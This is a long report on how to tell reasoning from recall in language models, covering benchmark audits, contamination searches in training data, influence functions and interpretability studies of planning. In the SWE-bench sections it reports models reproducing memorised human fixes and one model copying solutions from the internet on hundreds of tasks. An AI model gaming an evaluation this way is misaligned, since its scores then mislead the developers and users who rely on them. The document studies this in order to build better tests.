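Problem 1, which Astra also solved, concerns sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum. Both {1, 2, 4, 8} and {3, 5, 6, 7} have this property, and the second has a smaller largest number. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of n numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. The best earlier constructions had brought this fraction down to about 0.22. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be as small as you like. The proof uses linear algebra, though Bloom found it more natural to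 restate it in terms of lattices, which are regular arrangements of points.

After a brief look, Adamczewski and Bloom thought that the six disproofs of Problem 74 contained three distinct arguments, and that the four proofs of Problem 126 also contained three. They stress that it will take time to form a proper opinion. A model that was recalling one stored argument would be unlikely to produce this variety.

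They also point out that solutions to open problems often combine existing ideas, and even a famous problem may need only a small change to a known method. The same is true of human work, so recombining known ideas doesn't by itself rule out reasoning. The unit distance proof suggests that a shared mathematical structure can be enough for a model to apply a known method, even when the problems look very different.

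### From the proof back to the process

Checking a proof shows whether it is correct, not how the model found it. One model might work out why an approach fails and fix the problem, while another might produce thousands of flawed arguments before producing one that passes. The Navier–Stokes agents wrote about 130 billion tokens, which is enough for a great deal of trial and error. Researchers would need to see the failed attempts and the full working to tell these processes apart.

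Mathematics also suits the way developers train reasoning models. Medicine and materials science have nothing comparable to Lean, and Understanding AI says the ability to solve the hardest mathematical problems may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding. Epoch's test covers only part of mathematical work, because Bloom supplied the questions. The mathematician Daniel Litt says that in his research, discovering what to prove is often much harder than proving it.

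## Audits of benchmarks and what a better one needs

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule. The score matters only as evidence of something else, unlike a proof of an open problem, which is valuable in itself. People usually take the score as a measure of an ability such as reasoning, and construct validity is the degree to which the score supports that interpretation. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers needed tests for traits, such as personality, that they couldn't observe directly.

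GSM8K is meant to test multi-step mathematical reasoning with school word problems, and its score is the share of answers that match the key. But the score also depends on reading the question correctly and doing the arithmetic, so a low score need not mean weak reasoning. Phi-2, for example, had trouble with larger numbers.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how well published benchmarks support the claims people base on them. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, the latest from 2024. Searching titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" left 2,189. GPT-4o mini then removed papers that weren't mainly about a new benchmark for text or images, which left 522. 29 experts read these and kept 445.

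For each paper, one expert answered a standard list of questions about the ability, the task, the scoring and the conclusions. A second expert independently did the same for 46 of the papers. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, so the percentages are approximate.

Most papers (78.2 percent) defined the ability they set out to measure, though nearly half of the definitions were contested. Only 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 32.4 percent included a human baseline. About half gave some evidence that their benchmark measured the intended ability.

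Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations: define the ability being tested, measure only that ability, choose representative items, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination, use statistics, analyse the errors, and argue for the benchmark's validity. The advice on representative items matters especially for mathematics tests. Contestants take the AIME without a calculator, so its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A good score on the AIME therefore doesn't predict how well a model will do with larger numbers.

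The review left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, including some of the most widely quoted ones. It also assessed papers rather than individual test items, and even a carefully described benchmark can have wrong answers in its key that only an audit would find.

### Coding tests that reject correct answers

SWE-bench tasks come from real bug reports in open-source software. The model gets the report and the code from before the bug was fixed, and its version must pass hidden tests taken from the human fix. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review these tasks and released the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

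OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review. OpenAI chose 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers examined each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of the tasks. Most often, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. In one task, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that the bug report never mentions, so a working fix with any other name fails. In another, the human fix dealt with three bugs and the tests check all three, but the task describes only one.

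The 59.4 percent applies only to tasks that o3 often failed. It comes to about 82 tasks, or 16 percent of the full 500. If no model could pass those tasks without inside knowledge, the highest score a model could get honestly would be about 84 percent, and the best model had already reached 80.9 percent. The remaining failures are therefore weak evidence of what models can't do.

OpenAI also found signs that models had seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter named "edit_only", which the task description doesn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning trace included the parameter and roughly which release of the software had introduced it. When OpenAI prompted GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to recall tasks, all three reproduced details of some fixes written by humans, and Gemini did so from a task's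 ID alone.

Faulty items lower the score of a model that works from the description. Remembering the fix from training raises a model's score, and it helps most on these items because the fix supplies names that the description omits. A model that remembers more fixes could therefore outscore one that is better at programming.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher flagged 200 tasks as broken, and a panel of engineers flagged 249. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. The best score had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. Scores can exceed 70 percent even if 30 percent of tasks are broken, because some of the broken tasks have tests that check too little, so incomplete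 fixes pass.

In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. This figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's 30 percent, because many of the repairs only changed how the grading software ran. The most common fault in the task descriptions was omitting requirements that the tests enforced. The team gave each rewritten description to an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor its solution, and kept the rewrite only if the engineer's solution passed. They also found that one model had copied solutions from the internet on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked the source, the model solved only 237 of those tasks.

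Both teams examined tasks that particular models had failed. This is an efficient way to find tests that reject correct answers, but it can miss tests that accept wrong ones, and it favours the models whose failures are examined. Claude Opus 5, one of the models whose failures Dan and colleagues examined, solved 99.4 percent of the repaired set. *CodeAssay* (2026) shows why auditors should also check successes. After an audit of its tests, regrading 1,890 programs turned 83 passes into failures and 87 failures into passes. This changed 9 percent of the grades but hardly moved the overall pass rate.

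### Errors in FrontierMath

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, most of them unpublished, with final answers that a program can check. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the June update corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42 percent of the original 350.

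An error in the question or the answer key can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong, as happened with the unsolvable River Crossing puzzles. It can also reward a model for making the same mistake as the problem's author. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a company blog post and so a weak source, reports that scores rose after the correction but the ranking of models stayed about the same. If so, the errors had mainly made the models look less capable than they were.

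### Requirements for a test of reasoning

The audits and the experiments in earlier sections suggest ten requirements. The table gives a mistake that each one helps to prevent.

| Requirement | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| A stated definition of the ability | Treating a score on word problems as a measure of logic in general |
| Fresh or generated items | Crediting a model with solving a problem it remembers |
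| Matched variants that differ in one respect | Blaming new names for a drop that larger numbers caused |
| A human baseline on the same items | Mistaking a harder question for a weakness of models |
| A check of the method as well as the answer | Counting an accidental rule as the intended one |
| Several test inputs per rule | Counting one lucky answer as understanding |
| A fixed and published harness | Comparing scores from different set-ups, as people did with ARC-AGI-3 |
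| Item audits | Marking correct answers wrong, or wrong answers correct |
| Uncertainty that allows for related items | Mistaking chance for a real difference |
| A prediction made in advance | Interpreting any result as support for one's own view |

An item audit needs evidence beyond the auditor's opinion. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) used two AI systems to audit 2,265 coding tasks, and counted a suspected fault only if they could reproduce it by running code. To show that a test was too strict, they had to write a solution that followed the task description but failed the test. The two systems debated 374 tasks, mostly because their ratings differed or were uncertain, and cleared 171 of them after reviewing each other's solutions.

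To measure the uncertainty in a benchmark score, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) starts from the standard error, which is how far the score would typically move if the tester drew new questions of the same kind. If a model answers a share p of n unrelated questions correctly, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). A model that gets 80 percent on 400 questions has a standard error of 2 points, and its 95 percent interval extends about 4 points either way.

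Related questions provide less evidence than unrelated ones, as with the GSM-Symbolic variants. DROP, a reading test, has many questions about each passage. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) similarly keeps all paraphrases of a question together when it estimates uncertainty. It cites a finding that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60 percent too small.

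### A small benchmark on paper

Blocksworld is simple enough to show how a test could meet all ten requirements. The test would measure whether a model can find a valid plan from stated rules, including rules under which a familiar method fails. Each problem would have eight blocks and be solvable in 12 moves or fewer. A solver that got each move right 99 percent of the time would complete 12 moves without error nearly 90 percent of the time, so occasional slips couldn't explain a very low score.

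The designers write 40 altered rules. One might limit the table to three towers, and another might forbid red blocks on blue ones. For each rule, a program generates ten new problems, or 400 in all. Each problem has four versions, which combine the usual or made-up names with the usual rules or the altered one, for a total of 1,600 items.

The program keeps a problem only if its shortest plan is equally long with and without the altered rule, and both shortcuts described in the first section break that rule. For example, suppose a table has room for three towers. A stands on B, C and D each stand alone on the table, and the goal is A on B on C. Both shortcuts begin by putting A on the table, which would make a fourth tower. A solver can instead move A onto D, B onto C, and A onto B. Three moves is also the minimum on an unlimited table.

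The altered version may still be harder for anyone who normally uses a shortcut, so people must take the test too. The testers recruit 240 people and give each of them 20 problems as text, never two versions of the same one, which provides three human answers per item. The main result is the excess drop, which is how much more accuracy the model loses than people do when the rule changes.

Each model gets one attempt per item without tools, using a published prompt and a generous token limit. A validator checks each plan and records whether it matches the plan a shortcut would produce. This gives some evidence of the model's method without relying on the model's own description.

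The testers must also check the test. For each altered rule, a programmer who has seen only the written rule builds a second validator, and the two validators must agree on thousands of random plans. A program that uses a shortcut should pass every item with the usual rules and fail every item with an altered one, while a classical planner should pass them all. If either program gives a different result, the testers need to fix the items before testing any model. When one model takes the same version twice, its score should not drop by more than chance would explain.

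The scores below are invented to show what each hypothesis predicts, in percent.

| Solver | Usual names, usual rules | New names, usual rules | Usual names, altered rule | New names, altered rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90 | 85 | 80 | 75 |
| Model that matches familiar wording | 95 | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| Model with a stored method that ignores names | 95 | 95 | 5 | 5 |
| Model that depends partly on resemblance | 95 | 85 | 60 | 50 |
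| Model that plans from the stated rules | 95 | 90 | 85 | 80 |

When the rule changes but the usual names stay, the model that depends partly on resemblance loses 35 points and people lose 10, so the model's excess drop is 25 points. Kambhampati's "somewhere in the middle" would probably look like this. The model that plans from the stated rules has no excess drop.

Before the test, the researchers commit to a threshold of 10 points. If the whole 95 percent interval for the excess drop is above 10, the result counts against general planning. If the whole interval is below 10, it counts against dependence on a stored method. If the interval includes 10, the result is undecided. A model that scores below 70 percent with the usual names and rules gets no verdict, because its accuracy has too little room to fall.

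Four hundred problems should be enough for this. If the altered rule changes a model's result on a fifth of the problems, the standard error of its drop is about √(0.2/400), or 2.2 points. Random variation in the human answers and differences between rules add to this error. If the effect typically varies by 10 points from one rule to another, the total standard error is a little over 3 points, and the interval extends 6 or 7 points either way. The test would then give the right verdict more than four times in five for a model whose true excess drop was 0 or 20 points. The Python library *evalci* (2026) can do similar calculations for comparing two models, and it uses the same conventional target of an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference.

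### Secrecy, narrow tasks and saturation

The altered rules have to stay secret until the models take the test, which makes it hard for outsiders to check the test. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 core problems. It has the solutions to all but 50 of them, and Epoch can't share the problems with others without OpenAI's written permission. So OpenAI can see most of the answers to a test its own models take, but independent mathematicians can't check most of the problems. Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024, and the major correction came 19 months later. The designers of the Blocksworld test could publish every rule, problem and answer right after the first round, but they would then need new rules for the next one.

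Generated tasks are also narrow. All 1,600 items are about moving blocks, and a model that plans well on them could still plan badly on other tasks. Tasks from real work cover a wider range, but they are much harder to specify completely, as the SWE-bench audits showed. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks.

Finally, models improve so fast that a test may soon stop distinguishing between them. On the repaired SWE-bench Pro, eleven systems scored between 87.2 and 99.4 percent. Dan and colleagues therefore also report results on a harder subset, where the lowest score is 52.9 percent. But the subset has only 51 tasks, and the top two systems are three tasks apart.

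The best models might get near-perfect scores on the Blocksworld test as soon as it is released, since Gemini 3.1 Pro already solves many problems with far more blocks. The test would then be useless for ranking those models, but near-perfect scores on all four versions would still be strong evidence that they don't depend on the usual names or on either shortcut.

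## Searching the training data

A model can get the same test score by recalling answers or by working them out. Someone who has the model's training data can search that data for the test questions to help tell which it did.

### Exact copies, paraphrases and problems of the same kind

The question about Sophie's toys could appear in training data in several forms. An exact copy has the same words and numbers. A paraphrase might describe a shop with 31 pens, 8 rulers and 9 erasers, where a new box of pencils brings the total to 62. The answer is still 14, so a model that has learned to ignore the wording could reuse it. A problem of the same kind differs in both wording and numbers, such as one with Maria's 47 blocks and a total of 230, so it provides the method but not the answer.

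Developers usually look for test questions in the training data by matching strings. For GPT-3, OpenAI searched for runs of 13 words that also appeared in a test. The question about pens shares no such run with the one about toys, so this search would miss it. Searching for much shorter runs wouldn't solve the problem, because ordinary phrases would produce many false matches.

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "semantic duplicate" for a training item that is worded differently from a test item but would teach a model enough to solve it. This covers paraphrases and many problems of the same kind. For example, MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, includes a task to turn a list of lists into one plain list. The training data contained another function that did this, with different names and a different technique.

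### Duplicates in Olmo 3's training data

Spiesberger and colleagues searched the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes all the data it trains the model on. They used all the data from later training and a 1 percent sample of the pretraining text, about 260 gigabytes in total. A program turned each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. For each test item, the researchers looked at the closest 0.1 percent of training texts and had Gemini models judge up to 100 of them per dataset.

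They found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP task and for 76 percent of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. None of the string-matching and similar methods they tried would have removed more than 6.5 percent of the duplicates. They also found exact copies of at least 49.5 percent of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in Olmo's reinforcement learning data. The Olmo team has since fixed this.

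The researchers call their figures lower bounds because they searched only part of the data and the first judge missed some duplicates. But that judge also wrongly flagged up to 5.5 percent of the non-duplicates in a hand-checked sample. One wrong flag among hundreds of candidates is enough to make a test item look duplicated, so the CodeForces figure depends heavily on the second, stronger judge that rechecked the flagged pairs. The MBPP result is more reliable, since about 40 percent of the closest matches were duplicates. It is also less surprising, because many programmers have written code to flatten a list.

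### What training on duplicates does to scores

To measure the effect, the team split each of three benchmarks in half and trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, with worked solutions written by Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested the model on the original items from both halves and on a related benchmark as a control. For MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories, the control was TrueDetective. For ZebraLogic, it was ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions unrelated to Chollet's ARC. For MBPP, a set of Python tasks, it was HumanEval, which also consists of Python tasks.

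| Training | Duplicated half | Other half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR: none | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| MuSR: exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| MuSR: semantic duplicates | 87.5% | 87.9% | 29.8% |
| ZebraLogic: none | – | 36.9% | 50.1% |
| ZebraLogic: exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic: paraphrases | 39.2% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
| MBPP: none | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| MBPP: exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
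| MBPP: semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

On MuSR, accuracy rose by up to 22 points, and by about as much on the half of the items that had no duplicates, so the model can't have been recalling answers to particular items. It had learned something that works on MuSR in general, but its score on TrueDetective stayed about the same. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation.

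The controls are weak evidence that the learning was shallow, as the researchers acknowledge. Olmo scored 28 percent on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24. A model that can hardly do a test may show no gain even if its reasoning has improved. There is also no obvious reason why practice on logic puzzles would help with science questions. HumanEval is the most suitable of the three controls because it tests the same skill as MBPP. The gain carried over to it, with the score rising from 55.3 to 67.0 percent. Exact copies of MBPP tasks produced no such gain, so the variety of the semantic duplicates may have helped the model learn something more general about programming.

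The team also tested training with fewer duplicates. They estimated from MBPP that about 4 in 10,000 training examples are semantic duplicates of any given item. They trained three base models on 10,000 examples, including four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR items. After ten passes through the data, accuracy on the other MuSR items was 10 to 11 points higher than after training without duplicates. For Olmo, about half of the gap arose because the model trained without duplicates got worse in the later passes.

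This rate of duplication is realistic for a benchmark of simple, common tasks like MBPP, but the team found no natural duplicates of MuSR in the data they searched. The experiment therefore shows that duplicates at this rate can inflate a score, not that they have inflated published MuSR scores.

### Qwen2.5 and the MATH-500 questions

Alibaba publishes the Qwen models but not their training data, so researchers have to look in the models' output for signs that they have seen test questions. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 percent of each question in MATH-500, a popular set of competition-style problems. The model completed 54.6 percent of the questions word for word and answered 53.6 percent correctly from the partial text. The figures for Llama3.1-8B, a Meta model of similar size, were 3.8 and 2.4 percent.

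Given partial LiveMathBench questions from May 2025, after its release, Qwen2.5 completed none of them and gave the right answer to only 2 percent. This is strong evidence that MATH-500 questions, and probably their solutions, were in its training data. But the model also did well on newer problems when Wu and colleagues gave it complete questions, so the evidence doesn't show that it could only recite.

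The finding mattered because many researchers used Qwen2.5 and MATH-500 to study reinforcement learning. Some had reported that Qwen's scores rose even when training rewarded answers at random. The same training did little to raise Llama's scores. The Qwen result seemed to suggest that reinforcement learning could bring out reasoning ability without any information about which answers were right.

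Wu and colleagues considered two explanations. Qwen might be so good at mathematics that almost any training helps, or random rewards might help it recall answers it had memorised. To tell which was right, they generated new arithmetic expressions with up to 20 steps and repeated the training on those with five and ten steps. Correct rewards improved Qwen steadily, until it did better than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers made its performance collapse.

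They also suggest how random rewards could strengthen memorised answers. The training algorithm limits how far one update can change a token's probability, here to 20 percent either way. If a token starts at 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and the algorithm counteracts a move beyond either one. If it starts at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so nothing counteracts upward drift. Tokens that are already likely therefore become more likely, and memorised solutions consist mostly of such tokens.

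Qwen scored much lower when the prompt used the official chat format, and part of the original gain was only adaptation to that format. Besides being fresh, the new test differs from MATH-500 because it consists of bare arithmetic and gives credit for close answers, so it doesn't prove that memory caused the whole effect. But gains on MATH-500 shown only with Qwen2.5 are now poor evidence that a training method teaches reasoning. This criticism doesn't apply to the results with correct rewards, because they appeared on fresh problems.

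### Influence functions

Finding a document in the training data doesn't show that the document affected the model's answer. The direct test is to remove the document, train the model again and see what changes, but this is impractical for billions of documents. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining.

In a simple example, a model has one adjustable number, which training sets to the average of the data. With the data 2, 4 and 9, the average is 5, and without the 9 it would be 3. An influence function estimates the effect of removing the 9 by calculating how fast the average moves when the 9 counts slightly less, then extrapolating to removing it completely. This gives 3.67, which underestimates the drop. With 1,000 numbers, the estimated change would be within about 0.1 percent of the true one.

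For a language model, the calculation uses gradients, which list how a small change in each parameter would affect the model's error on a text:

influence = (gradient for the answer)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × (gradient for the document)

If the two gradients point in similar directions, learning from the document also makes the answer more likely. The Hessian, H, describes how the slope of the error changes as the parameters move. Including it corrects for some parameters moving more easily than others. H is far too large to compute for a real model, so researchers approximate it.

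Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used this method on two Cohere models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions per model. The reasoning questions were simple, such as calculating (7 − 4) × 7, finding the slope of a line through two points, or solving a linear equation.

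For the smaller model, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55 percent of the factual questions but only 7.4 percent of the reasoning questions. For the larger model, the figures were 30 percent and zero. The documents that most influenced the model's answers to the slope questions often contained a formula or code for calculating a slope. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question tended to influence the answers to the others, even though the numbers differed. Ruis and colleagues concluded that the models were applying procedures learned from many documents rather than retrieving answers.

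The search covered only a sample of the training data, so documents with the answers to the reasoning questions might lie outside it. But the sample did contain intermediate steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, and the documents with those steps ranked low. This makes it less likely that the model relied on answers outside the sample, but doesn't rule it out.

### What later work has added

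In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether influence functions find the right documents. They identified every sentence they could that contained a certain fact or grammatical construction, then trained one small model with those sentences and another without them. If only the first model learned the fact or construction, a good method should rank those sentences highly.

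With the best method for each case, such sentences made up 86 percent of the ten most influential for constructions like "there are few cars", but only 30 percent for reflexives like "himself". A simple keyword search found the reflexives perfectly. For facts, the share was at most 35 percent. Most of the other highly ranked sentences were related in some way, such as by mentioning Paris but not France.

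This weakens the conclusion from Ruis and colleagues, because an influence function can miss the documents that taught a model an answer. Their comparison still has some value, since the same method found answers much more often for facts than for reasoning. But models may not answer factual questions purely by retrieval either. In a model trained on Wikipedia, removing the sentences that supported the tested facts lowered accuracy on them by only 3.2 points, from 20.5 percent. The models in this study were far smaller than Cohere's, so the method may work differently in larger models.

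For neural networks, *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) treats an influence score as a measure of how the model responds when a text gets more weight, not as a direct prediction of how the model would behave if retrained without that text. Training experiments avoid this problem. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports that pretraining on sequences generated by simple algorithms improved particular algorithmic reasoning skills, which supports the idea that models can learn procedures from examples.

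Reasoning models are harder to study in this way because they learn partly from their own attempts at problems. Removing one attempt changes the model, which then produces different attempts later. *RL-IF* (2026) points out that most attribution methods assume a fixed set of training data. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) distinguishes two questions about an attempt: what it contributed with all later data unchanged, and what would have happened without it if the later data had changed too.

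### Do learned procedures count as reasoning?

A model that has learned the slope formula can use it on any two points, including ones that weren't in its training data, so it isn't looking up memorized answers. People also learn the formula from textbooks, and they are still generally considered to be reasoning when they use it.

But a stored procedure may depend on resemblance at another level, as with the Blocksworld shortcut or a stored method for each planning domain. Ruis and colleagues found that documents had similar influence on questions of the same type, but mostly not across types. Their results suggest one procedure per task, and aren't evidence of a general ability behind all three. To show more than this, a model would have to choose, combine or change procedures for a task that its training data doesn't cover.

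Kambhampati's "approximate retrieval" can accommodate learned procedures if it includes retrieving methods, but then it no longer predicts that new numbers will cause failure.

### What outsiders can inspect

The developers of fully open models such as Olmo release the training data as well as the model. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches all 4.6 trillion training tokens of an Olmo model for passages that exactly match text in its answer. The tool's index sorts every position in the data alphabetically by the text that follows it, so finding a phrase is like looking up a word in a dictionary. A search takes about 4.5 seconds.

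In one example, Olmo solved a 2024 AIME problem and wrote out the calculation that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten. OLMoTrace found the same line in Olmo's training data. This doesn't show that the model copied the line, because the calculation is common and is only one step of the solution. Liu and colleagues warn that a match isn't evidence that the training text caused the output. Finding no match also proves little. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming the variables in code breaks up the matching passages, so for longer snippets the true source often no longer ranks first.

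Outsiders can't search the training data of the leading closed models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40, but the researchers had changed the indicators, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about, and no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. Publishing a model's weights doesn't solve this. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which publish theirs, averaged only 30. The index covers older models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025).

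Two laws require developers to disclose some information about their training data. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that offer general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. They must name the main public datasets, describe other sources in general terms, and list the top 10 percent of scraped domains by amount of content, though small companies can list fewer. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their datasets. The summary must include the sources, the approximate number of items, and whether the data include copyrighted works or personal information.

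Neither law requires companies to list individual documents or report overlap with benchmarks. A summary might show that a company scraped a website with AIME solutions, but not which problems the model was trained on, how often, or in what rewritten forms.

### The access that would answer the question

To learn what a model was trained on, researchers would need to search the data from every stage of training, including the problems used in reinforcement learning. They would also need to search any synthetic data, since developers often create rewritten versions of existing text. The search would have to find passages with similar meaning as well as matching text. To measure how much duplicates affect a model's scores, researchers would have to remove the duplicates, retrain the model and compare the results. Fully retraining a frontier model would be extremely expensive, but a company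 could run this test on smaller models trained on the same data.

Companies have reasons not to publish their training data. Competitors could copy their choice and mixture of data, which they keep as a trade secret. Publishing the data could mean distributing copyrighted works, and even a detailed list could help rights holders sue. Wan and colleagues mention that Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion. Privacy is a concern even for data that is already open, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that OLMoTrace could make personal information easier to find.

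These are mainly objections to publishing the data. An independent auditor could run the search inside the company and publish only the method and the number of exact and semantic duplicates for each benchmark. The public would have to trust the auditor, and the company would have to give the auditor access to all the data. Trade secrets would still be at some risk, but far less than if the data were public, and no copyrighted or personal text would need to leave the company.

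Developers who choose to publish their training data risk making their models look worse than others. Spiesberger and colleagues could find the duplicates in Olmo's data only because its developers had published it. They warn that it would be unfair to assume Olmo is unusually contaminated, and that doing so would give other developers a reason to keep their data closed.

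## Looking for plans inside the model

Test scores and training data don't settle how a model gets from a question to an answer. Researchers can study this more directly by examining the numbers the network computes along the way.

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model, has 62 layers and uses a list of 5,376 numbers for each token. Parts of each layer, called attention heads, copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. If a model has selected a word before writing it, that choice must be somewhere in this internal activity.

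### Why a probe is not enough

A probe is a simple classifier that tests whether a model's internal activity contains a certain piece of information. To look for a planned rhyme, researchers can have a model finish a thousand couplets, record its activity at the end of each first line, and train a probe to predict the last word of the second line from that activity. If the probe also works on new couplets, the activity contained information about the rhyme before the model wrote the second line.

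But a model's activity can contain information about its future words without any planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. When the model has just written 4, a probe can learn to predict that 12 will come four numbers later. The probe can do this by learning the link between 4 and 12 itself, even though the model only has to add two each time.

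Something similar can happen in real models. Hanna and Ameisen gave models the first sentence of a story and asked for a second sentence that introduced a new animal. For Llama-3-8B, a probe on the last token of the prompt could predict fairly well which of four common animals would appear. The researchers then replaced all the activity at that token with activity from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If the token held the plan, the story should have switched to that other animal, but this happened less than 10 percent of the time in every model. The plan might have been spread over several tokens, but the probe's success still didn't show that the model was using the information the probe had found.

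### Features, circuits and interventions

In one kind of intervention, called patching, researchers replace activity in the model with activity from another run. They can also set part of the activity to zero, or steer the model by adding numbers that push the output in a chosen direction. If the output changes as predicted, the activity was a cause of the output and not only correlated with it.

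Researchers have to find a concept in the model's activity before they can intervene on it alone. Single numbers in that activity are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. One solution is to train a second network, a transcoder, to imitate part of a layer using a much longer list of numbers, almost all of which are zero at any moment. In the transcoders for the Qwen-3 models that Hanna and Ameisen studied, this list has 163,840 entries. Each entry is a feature, which ideally responds to a single concept. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the words it makes more likely.

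A circuit is a map of how features affect one another and the output on a particular prompt. The map is approximate because the transcoder doesn't reproduce the layer perfectly and the calculation treats the model's attention to earlier tokens as fixed. Researchers therefore check a circuit by intervening on the model itself.

### Planning one word ahead

Hanna and Ameisen say that a model plans only if some internal representation meets two conditions:

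- Forward planning: the representation causes the model to write a particular word or concept at least two tokens later.
- Backward planning: the representation also causes the model to write words that prepare for it.

The second condition rules out many cases. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a representation of Austin may already be active at the word "Texas" and may cause the model to write "Austin" later. But the model would write "is" whatever the capital was, so writing "is" doesn't prepare for "Austin".

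To continue the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", the model has to write "an" first, and the right article depends on a noun it hasn't written yet. A similar example, "An astronomer", comes up in the LessWrong discussion of *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*. One of the researchers behind the work points out there that looking one word ahead helps even a model trained only to predict the next token.

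The 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model chose "an" more than 80 percent of the time in sentences that needed it. The two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always wrote "a" instead. In the larger model's circuit, features for "accountant" were active at the word "is", before the model had written "an" or "accountant". These features activated others that made "an" more likely.

When Hanna and Ameisen set the planning features to zero, the model became less likely to write "an" where it was correct. When they took sentences that models had got wrong and multiplied the features by five, "an" became more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Multiplying randomly chosen features didn't help. The interventions had almost no effect on sentences that needed "a", probably because the model writes "a" by default and needs a plan only to write "an".

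The evidence counts against two simpler explanations. One is that the feature for "accountant" favours "an" directly. When the researchers held all the other features fixed, so that only this direct effect remained, the interventions did much less. The other is that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word. This is unlikely to explain "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there is 1", where the researchers found similar features for the number 1.

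In *What's the Plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues found a similar effect in 23 open models, the smallest with 1 billion parameters. They took pairs of nouns such as "elephant" and "whale" and averaged each model's activity at the end of questions about each noun. Adding the difference between the two averages to the model's activity at the end of an elephant question made it answer "whale" more often. It also made the model write "a" more often and "an" less often before the noun.

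Maar and colleagues found a lower size limit partly because they used an easier standard. They measured whether a push changes the article at all, whereas Hanna and Ameisen measured whether a model gets the article right unaided. Some Qwen models that often got the article wrong also had planning features, so the two studies mostly agree about this task.

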